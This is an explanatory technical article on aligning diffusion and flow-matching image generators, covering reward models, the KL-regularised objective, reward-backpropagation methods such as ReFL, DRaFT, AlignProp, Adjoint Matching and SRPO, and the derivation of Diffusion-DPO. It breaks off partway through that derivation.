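# Reward backpropagation, preference optimisation, group-based online RL and forward-process RL for aligning image generators

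## How image generators work and what aligning them means

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related designs. Developers mix noise into real captioned images and train the network to predict how to remove it. The trained network then starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains.

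This first stage, pretraining, teaches the network to imitate its dataset, but the images it produces can still have faults. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong object counts and attributes, distorted bodies, unappealing styles and harmful content among the usual ones. It also notes that pretraining data are noisy and unlike the prompts that users write. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow-matching generator with 2.5 billion parameters that Stability AI released in 2024. On a standard test, it drew the requested number of objects in 50% of cases and put two objects in the requested arrangement in 24%, according to *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

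Alignment is a second stage of training that tries to close such gaps. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, define it as modifying a model so that its outputs adhere to specified human preferences or values. For images, this can mean following the prompt, looking appealing or avoiding unsafe content. Developers need a way to judge which images are better and a way to train the network to produce them without undoing what it learned in pretraining.

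### The forward process and the velocity

The forward process is the fixed procedure for adding noise. Take a clean image x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and choose a time t between 0 and 1. The noisy image is

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε.

At t = 0 this is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, every pixel slides along a straight line from one to the other. The rate of change along that line is the velocity,

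v = dx_t/dt = ε − x_0,

which is noise minus clean image, whatever the value of t. Under this scheme, which goes by the name rectified flow, the network v_θ receives x_t, t and the prompt c, and training minimises the average of

‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖²

over random images, noises and times. Here θ stands for the network's weights. Pretraining never has to run the generator from start to finish. Each example costs one draw of noise and one prediction.

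A velocity also gives an estimate of the clean image, x_t − t·v, because (1 − t)x_0 + tε − t(ε − x_0) = x_0. For example, if a pixel has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, then at t = 0.25 its noisy value is 0.5 and its velocity is −1.2, so the estimate is 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8. A trained network's velocity gives only an approximate estimate, because many clean images could have produced the same x_t and a squared-error loss pulls the prediction towards their average. The estimate is blurry when t is near 1 and gets close to the finished picture as t approaches 0.

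"Pixel" is a simplification. Lamba and colleagues explain that latent diffusion models do all of this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which saves a lot of computation. A separate decoder network converts the final latent into pixels.

Older diffusion models use a different mixture, √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise grows (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*). Their networks predict ε instead of the velocity, but a noise prediction also gives the velocity. On the straight-line path, for instance, v = (ε − x_t)/(1 − t). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the main formulations to a common time-dependent velocity field that carries noise to data. Alignment methods written for one kind of network therefore often work for the other.

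### Samplers, guidance and adapters

A sampler starts at t = 1 and works back to t = 0. An ODE sampler (for ordinary differential equation) follows the predicted velocity and adds no further randomness. In its simplest form, one step of length Δt is

x_{t−Δt} = x_t − Δt · v_θ(x_t, t, c).

The starting noise then fixes the image completely. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default.

An SDE sampler (for stochastic differential equation) injects fresh noise at every step. In the version that Liu and colleagues derive for rectified flow, one step towards the clean image is

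x_{t−Δt} = x_t − Δt · [v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ)] + σ_t √Δt · z,

where z is new Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. The added term in the square brackets is less opaque than it seems, because x_t + (1 − t)v_θ is the network's estimate of ε, by the same algebra that gave the clean image. An SDE step therefore removes more of the predicted noise than an ODE step would, then puts some new noise in. The two changes balance. For an exact velocity and very small steps, both samplers give the same distribution of noisy images at every t, although the individual paths differ and one starting noise can now end in many different pictures. The SDE step has another property that becomes important for reinforcement learning: given x_t, the next point follows a Gaussian with a mean and variance that anyone can write down.

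Most generators also rely on classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, with the prompt and without it, and extrapolates from one prediction past the other:

v_CFG = v(no prompt) + w · [v(prompt) − v(no prompt)].

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on compositional prompts from 0.24 to 0.63 and its accuracy at rendering text from 0.12 to 0.59, with no change to the weights. In the user data collected for *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), people usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to images made with a scale of 3. A baseline score means little without knowing the guidance setting,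 because one paper can report a gain from 0.24 and another a gain from 0.63 when both started from identical weights.

Alignment runs often train only a small addition to the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices B and A, and the layer uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W. The rank r is the narrow dimension of B and A, and α is a scaling constant. Zheng and colleagues used r = 32 and α = 64. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, rank 32 means training 128,000 numbers instead of 4 million, about 3%. Switching off BA restores the original model exactly, which is convenient when a method compares the trained model with the original.

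### What the rewards measure

A reward r(x, c) is a score for an image x given its prompt c. Some rewards are neural networks that researchers fit to human choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, write as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a, c) − r(b, c)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Training adjusts the reward network to maximise the probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and different reward models do not share a common scale. For example, Zheng and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance scores 0.85 on ImageReward, 22.34 on PickScore and 0.279 on HPSv2.1.

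| Reward | What it scores | Where the judgement comes from | Usable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Overall preference: prompt match, fidelity, harmlessness | 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators | Yes |
| PickScore | Which image a user would pick for their own prompt | 583,747 choices by users of a web app | Yes |
| HPSv2.1 | Overall preference: prompt match and visual appeal | Paid annotators; 798,090 choices for version 2 | Yes |
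| GenEval | Objects, counts, colours, positions | Object detector, colour classifier and fixed rules | No |
| OCR accuracy | Spelling of text in the image | Text-recognition program and a count of errors | No |

ImageReward builds on BLIP, a network pretrained to relate images and text. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, which maps an image and a caption to two vectors and uses their inner product to measure how well the caption fits the image. Fine-tuning then shifts the score from measuring that fit towards predicting which images people would choose.

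Xu and colleagues report that ImageReward agreed with human choices on 65.1% of test pairs, about as often as two of their annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). PickScore reached 70.5% on its own test set, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, though Kirstain and colleagues note that the experts didn't know what the original user had in mind. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher accuracy of 83.3% for version 2 of HPS. There are two reasons to discount that figure. Wu, Hao and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on the same test set, and its pairs come from nine generators of very unequal quality, which makes it easier for people to agree as well. On the ImageReward test set, whose images all come from Stable Diffusion, the same scorer was 65.7% accurate. This lower figure is probably the better guide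 for alignment, since an alignment run typically compares images from a single generator. Both accuracies are for version 2, not the later release HPSv2.1.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a checker with 553 template prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, counting, colours, relative position, and two objects with a different colour each. A detector finds the objects in the image and discards any detection below a confidence threshold. Simple rules then check the number of objects, or the relative position of their centres, against the prompt. For colour, the program greys out each object's background and a CLIP classifier classifies the object's colour. The image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. These verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

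A pass-or-fail score provides little information for training, so Liu and colleagues give partial credit in Flow-GRPO. Their counting reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, where N_gen is the number of objects in the image and N_ref is the number in the prompt. An image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. Their text reward is max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0), where N_e is the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text. Rendering "BAKERY" as "BAKRY" scores 0.83 because it requires one edit and the requested word has six characters.

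GenEval and OCR accuracy are not differentiable, even with partial credit. A reward is differentiable if one can compute how it changes when each pixel changes slightly. The three preference models are differentiable because they are smooth functions from pixels to score. A count, however, stays at three as pixels change slightly, then jumps to four at some threshold. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so methods that need the reward's gradient cannot use GenEval or OCR accuracy.

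### The common objective and its optimum

The simplest way to use a reward is to generate many images and keep the one that scores highest, which requires no training. Kirstain and colleagues found that raters preferred the image PickScore selected over the plain model's output 71.4% of the time. But every request requires generating extra images that are then discarded, and selection can only find images the model already produces reasonably often, a limit that Ma and colleagues stress. Changing the model avoids both problems.

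It also creates a new one, since a model that chases the score alone may drift somewhere strange. The usual objective therefore combines the expected reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model p_ref, the frozen model that training starts from:

J(p) = E_p[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

Here p is the trained model's distribution of images for the prompt, and E_p is an average over images from it. KL(p ‖ p_ref) = E_p[log p(x|c) − log p_ref(x|c)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

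This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and write r as β log exp(r/β):

J(p) = −β · E_p[ log( p / (p_ref · exp(r/β)) ) ].

The expression p_ref · exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all images, and define

p_tilt(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z.

Then J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p_tilt). The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when p = p_tilt. The optimum is therefore the reward-tilted distribution p_tilt, which is the reference distribution with every image reweighted by exp(r/β). Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt does not change the optimum, because the constant cancels when we normalise by Z. An image that the reference model cannot produce keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

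A small example shows the role of β. Suppose that, for the prompt "a bakery window with a sign that says OPEN", the generator can make only four images, A, B, C and D, with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose also that the reference model gives each image a probability of one quarter, so the average reward is 0.5.

| β | A (0.2) | B (0.4) | C (0.6) | D (0.8) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
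| Reference model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

At β = 0.2, the tilted distribution achieves J = 0.61. Always producing D would give the top reward of 0.8 but incur a penalty of 0.2 × log 4 ≈ 0.28, so J would be 0.52, barely above the 0.50 for leaving the model unchanged. The optimum keeps some variety because this lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. As β shrinks, the optimum becomes less varied, and with no penalty it produces D every time.

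### Why the probability of an image is hard to compute

Language-model developers already had a standard tool for this kind of objective, reinforcement learning (RL): sample outputs, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. The basic identity is

∇_θ E[r] = E[ r(x, c) · ∇_θ log p_θ(x|c) ],

where ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Everything on the right has to come from samples and from log p_θ, the log-probability of a finished output. A language model supplies this almost for free. It writes one token at a time and computes a probability for each, so the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum of numbers from a single pass of the network.

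An image generator outputs velocities, and no step of the process returns the probability of the final picture. Under an ODE sampler that probability (strictly a density) does exist and obeys a formula,

log p(x_0) = log p(x_1) + ∫ div v_θ(x_t, t, c) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where x_1 is the starting noise that leads to x_0. The divergence div v_θ asks, for every coordinate of the image, how the velocity in that coordinate changes as the coordinate itself changes, and adds up the answers. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 coordinates. A latent has far fewer, but still tens of thousands, and the sum is needed at every time along the path. Random probes give a cheaper and noisier estimate, which an RL method would then have to differentiate once more. An SDE sampler replaces this difficulty with another, since many different paths can end in the same image and its probability is an integral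 over all of them.

Xu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that latent diffusion models yield no likelihoods and that the language-model recipe therefore cannot work for them. Zheng and colleagues made the more careful claim that the ODE formula or bounds on the likelihood can provide approximations, but that these require a lot of computation or are biased. The KL penalty has the same problem because it also contains log p.

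Four families of alignment methods work around the obstacle, and they differ in the signal they would take from images A to D. Reward backpropagation uses the slope of the reward at each image, which gives the direction to change the pixels to raise the reward, so it needs a differentiable reward. Preference optimisation uses only the order within a pair, such as someone's choice of D over A. Group-based online RL uses how far each reward lies above or below the group's mean of 0.5 to make the denoising steps behind each image more or less likely. This is feasible because every SDE step has a simple Gaussian density. Forward-process RL also starts from the rewards of finished images, but it discards the denoising steps, adds fresh noise to the images and uses the rewards to adjust the ordinary pretraining loss.

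## Reward backpropagation in ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp

An ODE sampler, the latent decoder and a reward model together form one chain of ordinary computations, from starting noise to a score. If every link is differentiable, the same software that computes gradients in pretraining can work out how that score changes when any weight of the generator changes. Reward backpropagation treats the whole chain as one program and follows the gradient uphill:

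θ ← θ + η · ∇_θ r(sample(θ, c, x_1), c),

where sample(θ, c, x_1) is the image that the sampler makes from starting noise x_1, and η is the size of the update. No log-probability appears anywhere, so the difficulty of computing one does not arise. The method needs a reward with a useful slope instead, and that slope has to survive the trip back through the sampler.

A one-pixel example shows how reward backpropagation works. Suppose x_t = 1.0 at t = 0.5 and the network predicts v = −0.4. The estimate of the clean value is x_t − t·v = 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. Let the reward be −(x_0 − 2)², which peaks at x_0 = 2. At 1.2, the reward is −0.64 and its slope in x_0 is 1.6. A small increase in v lowers the estimate by half as much, so the reward's slope in v is 1.6 × (−0.5) = −0.8, and training should lower v. At v = −0.5, the estimate rises to 1.25 and the reward to −0.56. With a policy-gradient method,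 finding this direction would require sampling several values and comparing their rewards.

### ReFL: scoring a one-step estimate

The pixel example is almost the same as Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward. ReFL runs the sampler without tracking gradients up to a randomly chosen late step. It then makes one network call with gradient tracking on, uses the output to estimate the clean image directly, decodes that estimate and scores it. The gradient passes back through the reward model, the decoder and that one call.

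The step has to be late because the estimate is unreliable when t is near 1. Suppose that at t = 0.95 the finished pixel could be either 0 or 2, with equal odds. A well-trained network predicts the average, 1, which gets a reward of −1. But the finished pixel is never 1, and its two possible values score −4 and 0, which average −2. A reward that peaked at 1 would be worse, because the estimate would get a perfect score and a slope of zero although both possible values miss the target. The slope in v also contains the factor t, which makes it larger when t is near 1, where the estimate is poor. With the original reward, the slope is −1.9 here, more than twice as steep as at t = 0.5. In a real generator, such an estimate is a blurry image, which is something people never judged when they supplied the reward model's training data.

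Xu and colleagues measured when the one-step estimates become usable. In a 40-step run of Stable Diffusion, ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to estimates from the first 15 steps. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good results from bad ones. ReFL therefore picks its step from the last ten. Xu and colleagues found that training on only the last step was very unstable and gave bad results. They also alternated the reward updates with ordinary pretraining updates on 625,000 captioned images to slow overfitting to the reward.

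Annotators ranked images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned with ReFL against those from other methods on 466 prompts from real users. ReFL's images beat the original model's in 58.8% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on a dataset filtered by the reward had a win rate of 55.2%. Weighting the training loss by the reward had a win rate of only 39.5%, which was worse than no fine-tuning. ReFL's gain was modest, but in 2023 it showed that the reward's gradient provided useful information that filtering and reweighting did not.

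### DRaFT and AlignProp: differentiating the chain

ReFL's jump avoids backpropagating through most of the sampler. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) proposed DRaFT, which runs 50 denoising steps, always scores the finished image and passes the gradient back through every step.

For the ODE sampler, moving the gradient back by one step means multiplying it by that step's own sensitivity:

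∂r/∂x_t = (I − Δt · ∂v_θ/∂x_t)ᵀ · ∂r/∂x_{t−Δt}.

Here I is the identity matrix and ∂v_θ/∂x_t describes how the predicted velocity responds to changes in the noisy image. Each step also adds its own contribution to the gradient for the weights. In the pixel example, going from t = 0.5 to 0 in two steps of 0.25, with v = −0.4 both times, moves the pixel from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2. If the velocity does not depend on the pixel's value, the reward's slope with respect to each velocity is −0.4, and the sum is −0.8, as before. If the velocity falls by 2 for every unit the pixel rises, the factor in brackets is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and the slope with respect to the first velocity becomes −0.6. These factors multiply along the chain, so over 50 steps a factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 117, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.005.

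Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew with the number of steps it passed through. Limiting its length (gradient clipping) helped but did not fully solve the problem, so they also tested DRaFT-K, which backpropagates only through the last K steps and treats everything earlier as fixed input. DRaFT-1 differentiates only the final network call, and ReFL becomes the same algorithm if its randomly chosen step is always the last one.

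The last variant, DRaFT-LV (for "low variance"), computes several reward gradients from each finished image. It adds the small amount of noise that belongs to the final step, denoises in one network call and computes the reward's gradient, then repeats this with fresh noise and sums the gradients. Each gradient depends on the particular noise, so summing over several draws gives a steadier direction. Two extra draws add about 10% more computation, because generating the image already takes 50 network calls, and training was roughly twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1.

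Differentiating a long chain also takes a lot of memory, since the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every network call. Gradient checkpointing stores only the noisy latent at the start of each step and recomputes the other intermediate results from it when the backward pass reaches that step. This adds roughly one extra forward run of the chain. Checkpointing and LoRA together make full backpropagation practical on one GPU.

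*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents AlignProp, which uses the same two savings but chooses the cut-off at random. In the paper's experiments, backpropagating through the full chain made the model collapse within two epochs, producing the same image for every prompt. A fixed short cut-off would ignore the influence of early steps, so AlignProp draws the cut-off K uniformly between 0 and 50 for each update. Early steps then get some training, though much less than late ones, because the last step contributes to nearly every update and the first to about one in fifty. The formula does not reweight the steps to compensate.

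### What the first experiments found

The obvious alternative in 2023 was DDPO, a policy-gradient method by Kevin Black and colleagues that needs only reward scores. Clark and colleagues compared it with gradient-based methods on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. The reward came from a network that rates aesthetic quality from 1 to 10. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images, and the fastest gradient-based methods reached the same score more than 200 times faster. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported a smaller gap. On four A100 GPUs, AlignProp raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an HPSv2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. On animals absent from training, the aesthetic score was 5.64 for the original model, 6.82 after DDPO and 8.71 after AlignProp.

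Those scores all come from the reward that the models trained on. Human raters also favoured AlignProp, but less strongly. Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 responses per question on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Respondents preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's 82% of the time and to ReFL's 71% of the time. They judged that AlignProp's images fitted the prompt better than DDPO's 64% of the time and better than ReFL's 65% of the time.

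How far back the gradient should go is less settled. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates and obtained these scores on held-out prompts:

| Method | Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.347 |
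| DRaFT-LV | 1, with extra noise draws | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 1, at a random late step | 0.343 |

Short chains perform clearly better here, and the last-step training that Xu and colleagues found unstable works well. In the AlignProp experiments, however, K = 1 did worst, with an HPSv2 score of 0.291 after 100 epochs, compared with 0.314 for K = 10 and 0.330 for random K (all divided by ten to match the table's scale). The two groups used different versions of Stable Diffusion, training lengths and code, and neither paper isolates the cause of the disagreement. It would therefore be unwise to assume that either ranking holds for diffusion models in general.

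An experiment by Clark and colleagues helps explain why DRaFT-1 works. They applied the trained LoRA weights during only part of the sampling run. Although training had used the gradient from only the last step, the weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps before images changed much, and applying them early also mattered. The same network handles every noise level, so a change learned at the last step also affects the earlier ones. These effects are not guaranteed to be the right ones, however. The gradient from the last step alone was nearly orthogonal to the gradient from more than 30 steps, so the two would change the weights in largely unrelated directions.

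All of these methods ran into problems when trained for a long time. Clark and colleagues saw images improve at first and then converge on very similar high-scoring pictures. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the reward network did not prevent this. The best remedy they found was to multiply the LoRA weights by a constant below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. When they evaluated HPSv2-trained models with PickScore, this beat both early stopping and a KL penalty computed at the last step.

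### Adjoint Matching: aiming for the tilted distribution

DRaFT and AlignProp maximise the reward alone, and ReFL's pretraining loss limits this only roughly, so the final model depends largely on when training stops. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) aims instead to make the model match the reward-tilted distribution.

Fine-tuning can be treated as a control problem. The reference model's SDE sampler gradually denoises an image, and the trained model can add a steering term u_t at each moment, with a penalty of ½‖u_t‖². The expected total penalty equals the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' path distributions, given the same starting noise. Training maximises the expected reward r, divided by β, minus this penalty.

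Conditioning on the same starting noise biases the penalised optimum. In the bakery example, images A to D are equally likely, so with an ODE sampler a quarter of all starting noises always lead to A. Tilting a distribution with only one outcome changes nothing, so the penalised optimum is the reference model, whatever the rewards are. An SDE sampler with mild noise has a weaker form of the same bias, because starting noises that tend towards A still produce A too often.

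Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by training with so much early randomness that the finished image keeps no trace of its starting noise. For the straight-line path, this "memoryless" schedule is σ_t² = 2t/(1 − t), which grows without limit towards t = 1 and vanishes at t = 0. The sampling step simplifies to

x_{t−Δt} = x_t − Δt · [2v_θ + x_t/(1 − t)] + σ_t √Δt · z.

The paper proves that the optimum under this schedule is the tilted distribution, and that the trained velocity can then be used with any sampler, including the ordinary ODE sampler.

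Each training round samples a path in this way and takes the reward's gradient at its end, g_0 = ∇r(x_0)/β. It carries the gradient back step by step as in DRaFT, except that the sensitivities come from the frozen reference model:

g_t = (I − Δt · ∂/∂x_t [2v_ref + x_t/(1 − t)])ᵀ · g_{t−Δt}.

The network then learns by least squares to predict v_ref − (σ_t²/2) · g_t at each point on the path. The sign matches the pixel example, where the velocity should fall if a higher pixel value means more reward. The target includes the penalty because the correction to the reference velocity shrinks as β grows.

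Using the reference model's sensitivities is a deliberate simplification of the exact gradient, which has further terms that involve the trained model. These terms cancel on average at the optimum, so dropping them saves computation without moving the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) states that the carried-back quantity is a surrogate that generally differs from the true gradient along the path. It also derives a version for other noise schedules, but by the 2024 theorem this version is not guaranteed to reach the tilted distribution for every sampler.

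Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their own flow-matching model with ImageReward on 40,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, giving every method about the same running time. The scores below come from the ODE sampler. Diversity is the average distance between the features of different images generated for the same prompt.

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 17.9 | 18.2 | 56.5 |
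| ReFL | 23.1 | 19.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 (full chain) | 24.1 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 1,000 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 12,500 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 37.2 |

On HPSv2, the gap between DRaFT-1 and the stronger setting of Adjoint Matching is smaller than the standard errors. Adjoint Matching's main advantage is that it keeps ten more points of diversity at the same score and controls the trade-off with β instead of a stopping time. The least-squares form also matters, since plain backpropagation on the same control problem reached only 19.7. However, the gradient still depends on a long product of sensitivities, and freezing the model that supplies them stabilises the product but doesn't shorten it.

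### LaSRO: a slope for rewards that have none

The methods so far assume a differentiable reward, but more rewards qualify than one might expect. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and trained a model to produce images that compress easily. They also used an object detector's confidence scores, which vary smoothly, to add strawberries to fruit bowls and remove people from markets. A pass-or-fail verdict on whether an image shows four giraffes still provides no gradient to follow.

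A second network can learn to imitate such a verdict. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaSRO, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train a surrogate on pairs of images ranked by the true reward. The surrogate combines the encoder of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, with a small prediction head. It takes latents as input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the image decoder. Training then alternates between improving the generator on the surrogate and updating the surrogate on the generator's new images.

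Jia and colleagues designed LaSRO for generators compressed to one or two denoising steps. Policy-gradient methods do badly on these models because a two-step sampler injects noise only once, which leaves little to explore, and its second step is deterministic, so it has no probability to adjust. The map from noise to image is also very steep, so small changes can alter the reward sharply. They report that LaSRO outperformed DDPO and Diffusion-DPO, which learns from preference pairs, on these fast models.

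Using a surrogate relaxes the requirement for a differentiable reward, but the generator then follows the surrogate's gradient, which can be misleading between two images even when the surrogate ranks them correctly. Regular updates to the surrogate are meant to correct this as the generator moves into regions the surrogate has not seen, but they cannot rule it out.

### SRPO: training the early steps

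The third difficulty concerns the noisy steps near t = 1, which determine what the picture contains and where. Prabhudesai and colleagues disabled AlignProp's LoRA weights over different ranges of steps and confirmed that the early steps mainly changed the content and the late steps the fine detail. ReFL and DRaFT-1 compute no gradient for the early steps.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, get a clean picture at any noise level by remembering the noise. Their procedure, Direct-Align, starts from a finished image x_0, adds known noise ε to reach x_t, and lets the network do only a small part δ of the way back. The known velocity v = ε − x_0 covers the rest. On the straight-line path, the recovered image is

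x_t − δ·v_θ − (t − δ)·v = x_0 + δ·(v − v_θ),

the finished image plus a small multiple of the network's error. With δ around 0.025 to 0.075, the reward model sees something close to a real picture even at t = 0.95. In the pixel example, with x_0 = 1.2 and δ = 0.05, the reward's slope in v_θ is −0.05 × 1.6 = −0.08 at every t. The signal is small, but it has the right sign and is free of the averaging that spoils ReFL's early estimates.

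The full method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), also changes the reward. It scores the same image twice, once with a desirable phrase such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one such as "CG Render", and trains on the difference. A bias in the reward model that raises both scores by similar amounts, such as a bias towards saturated colour, largely cancels.

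Shen and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev, a large open flow-matching model from Black Forest Labs, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Annotators gave the top grade for overall quality to 5.3% of the original model's images and 29.4% of SRPO's. The shares for ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which Shen and colleagues reimplemented, were 3.1% and 4.7%, both below the original model. Direct-Align without the relative reward reached only 3.9%. The large gain therefore seems to come more from what SRPO rewards than from which steps it trains, and the phrases steered it towards realism, one of the qualities the annotators were grading. Training on early steps did help to limit over-smoothing and over-saturation. When Shen and colleagues trained Direct-Align on PickScore over different ranges of steps, annotators found these flaws in far more images after training on the last quarter alone.

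It is doubtful that these methods improve composition. Direct-Align's gradient adjusts an image whose layout the rollout has already fixed, and does not capture how changing an early step would lead to a different image. In the same experiment, GenEval scores fell from 0.678 for the original model to 0.668 with Direct-Align, 0.665 with SRPO, 0.656 with ReFL and 0.636 with DRaFT-LV. However, the HPSv2.1 reward does not check counts or positions, so the experiment did not test how the methods would perform with a reward that does.

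## Preference optimisation in Diffusion-DPO and its successors

Preference optimisation trains the generator directly on the data that researchers would otherwise use to fit a reward network. Each example is a pair of images for the same prompt, labelled with the one somebody preferred. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models in 2023, and Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image generators later that year as Diffusion-DPO.

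### From choices to a loss

The derivation starts from the reward-tilted distribution, p_tilt = p_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β log[ p_tilt(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ] + β log Z(c).

A reward and its tilted distribution therefore contain the same information, apart from one constant per prompt. In the bakery example with β = 0.2, tilting raises image D's probability from 0.25 to 0.644 and lowers image A's from 0.25 to 0.032. The log-ratios of tilted to original probability for the two images differ by log(0.644/0.032) ≈ 3. Multiplying by β gives 0.6, which is the gap between D's reward of 0.8 and A's of 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people choose D over A 65% of the time.

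DPO uses this relation in reverse. It treats the model in training, p_θ, as the tilted distribution of some unknown reward, writes that reward as a log-ratio, and adjusts the weights until the reward explains the recorded choices. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and both images share a prompt, so Z cancels. For a winner x^w and a loser x^l, the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded choice,

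L = −log σ( β log[p_θ(x^w|c)/p_ref(x^w|c)] − β log[p_θ(x^l|c)/p_ref(x^l|c)] ).

No separate reward network appears. As Lamba and colleagues observe, the generator serves to some extent as its own reward model.

### From whole images to denoising errors

The formula still contains log p_θ of a finished image, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Wallace and colleagues replace it in three steps, which *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) restates.

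Diffusion-DPO works with the whole denoising path. Every step of an SDE sampler has a Gaussian density, so the log-probability of a T-step path is a sum of T simple terms plus one for the starting noise. The starting noise has the same density under the trained model p_θ and the reference model p_ref, so its term cancels in their ratio. Diffusion-DPO applies the KL penalty to paths, where it is at least as large as the penalty on images. An image's reward is then, up to a constant, β times the average of log[p_θ(path)/p_ref(path)] over the paths that end in that image.

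The sum over T steps now sits inside the function −log σ, so every update would need all of them. But the sum equals T times the average over a randomly chosen step, and −log σ is convex. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function:

−log σ(E[u]) ≤ E[−log σ(u)].

If u is 0 at one step and 2 at another, the left side is −log σ(1) = 0.313 and the right side is (0.693 + 0.127)/2 = 0.410. Training can therefore draw one random step at a time and minimise an upper bound on the intended loss.

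The last obstacle is that the bound calls for noisy images from the paths by which the model would have reached x^w and x^l. Finding those paths would mean running the sampler backwards from each image. Diffusion-DPO adds noise with the forward process instead, which is an approximation and not another bound. Comparing Gaussians at one step then amounts to comparing squared denoising errors. For a velocity network, write

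e = ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖²,

with e_ref for the same error of the frozen reference model. The final loss is

L = −log σ( −B · [ (e^w − e^w_ref) − (e^l − e^l_ref) ] ),

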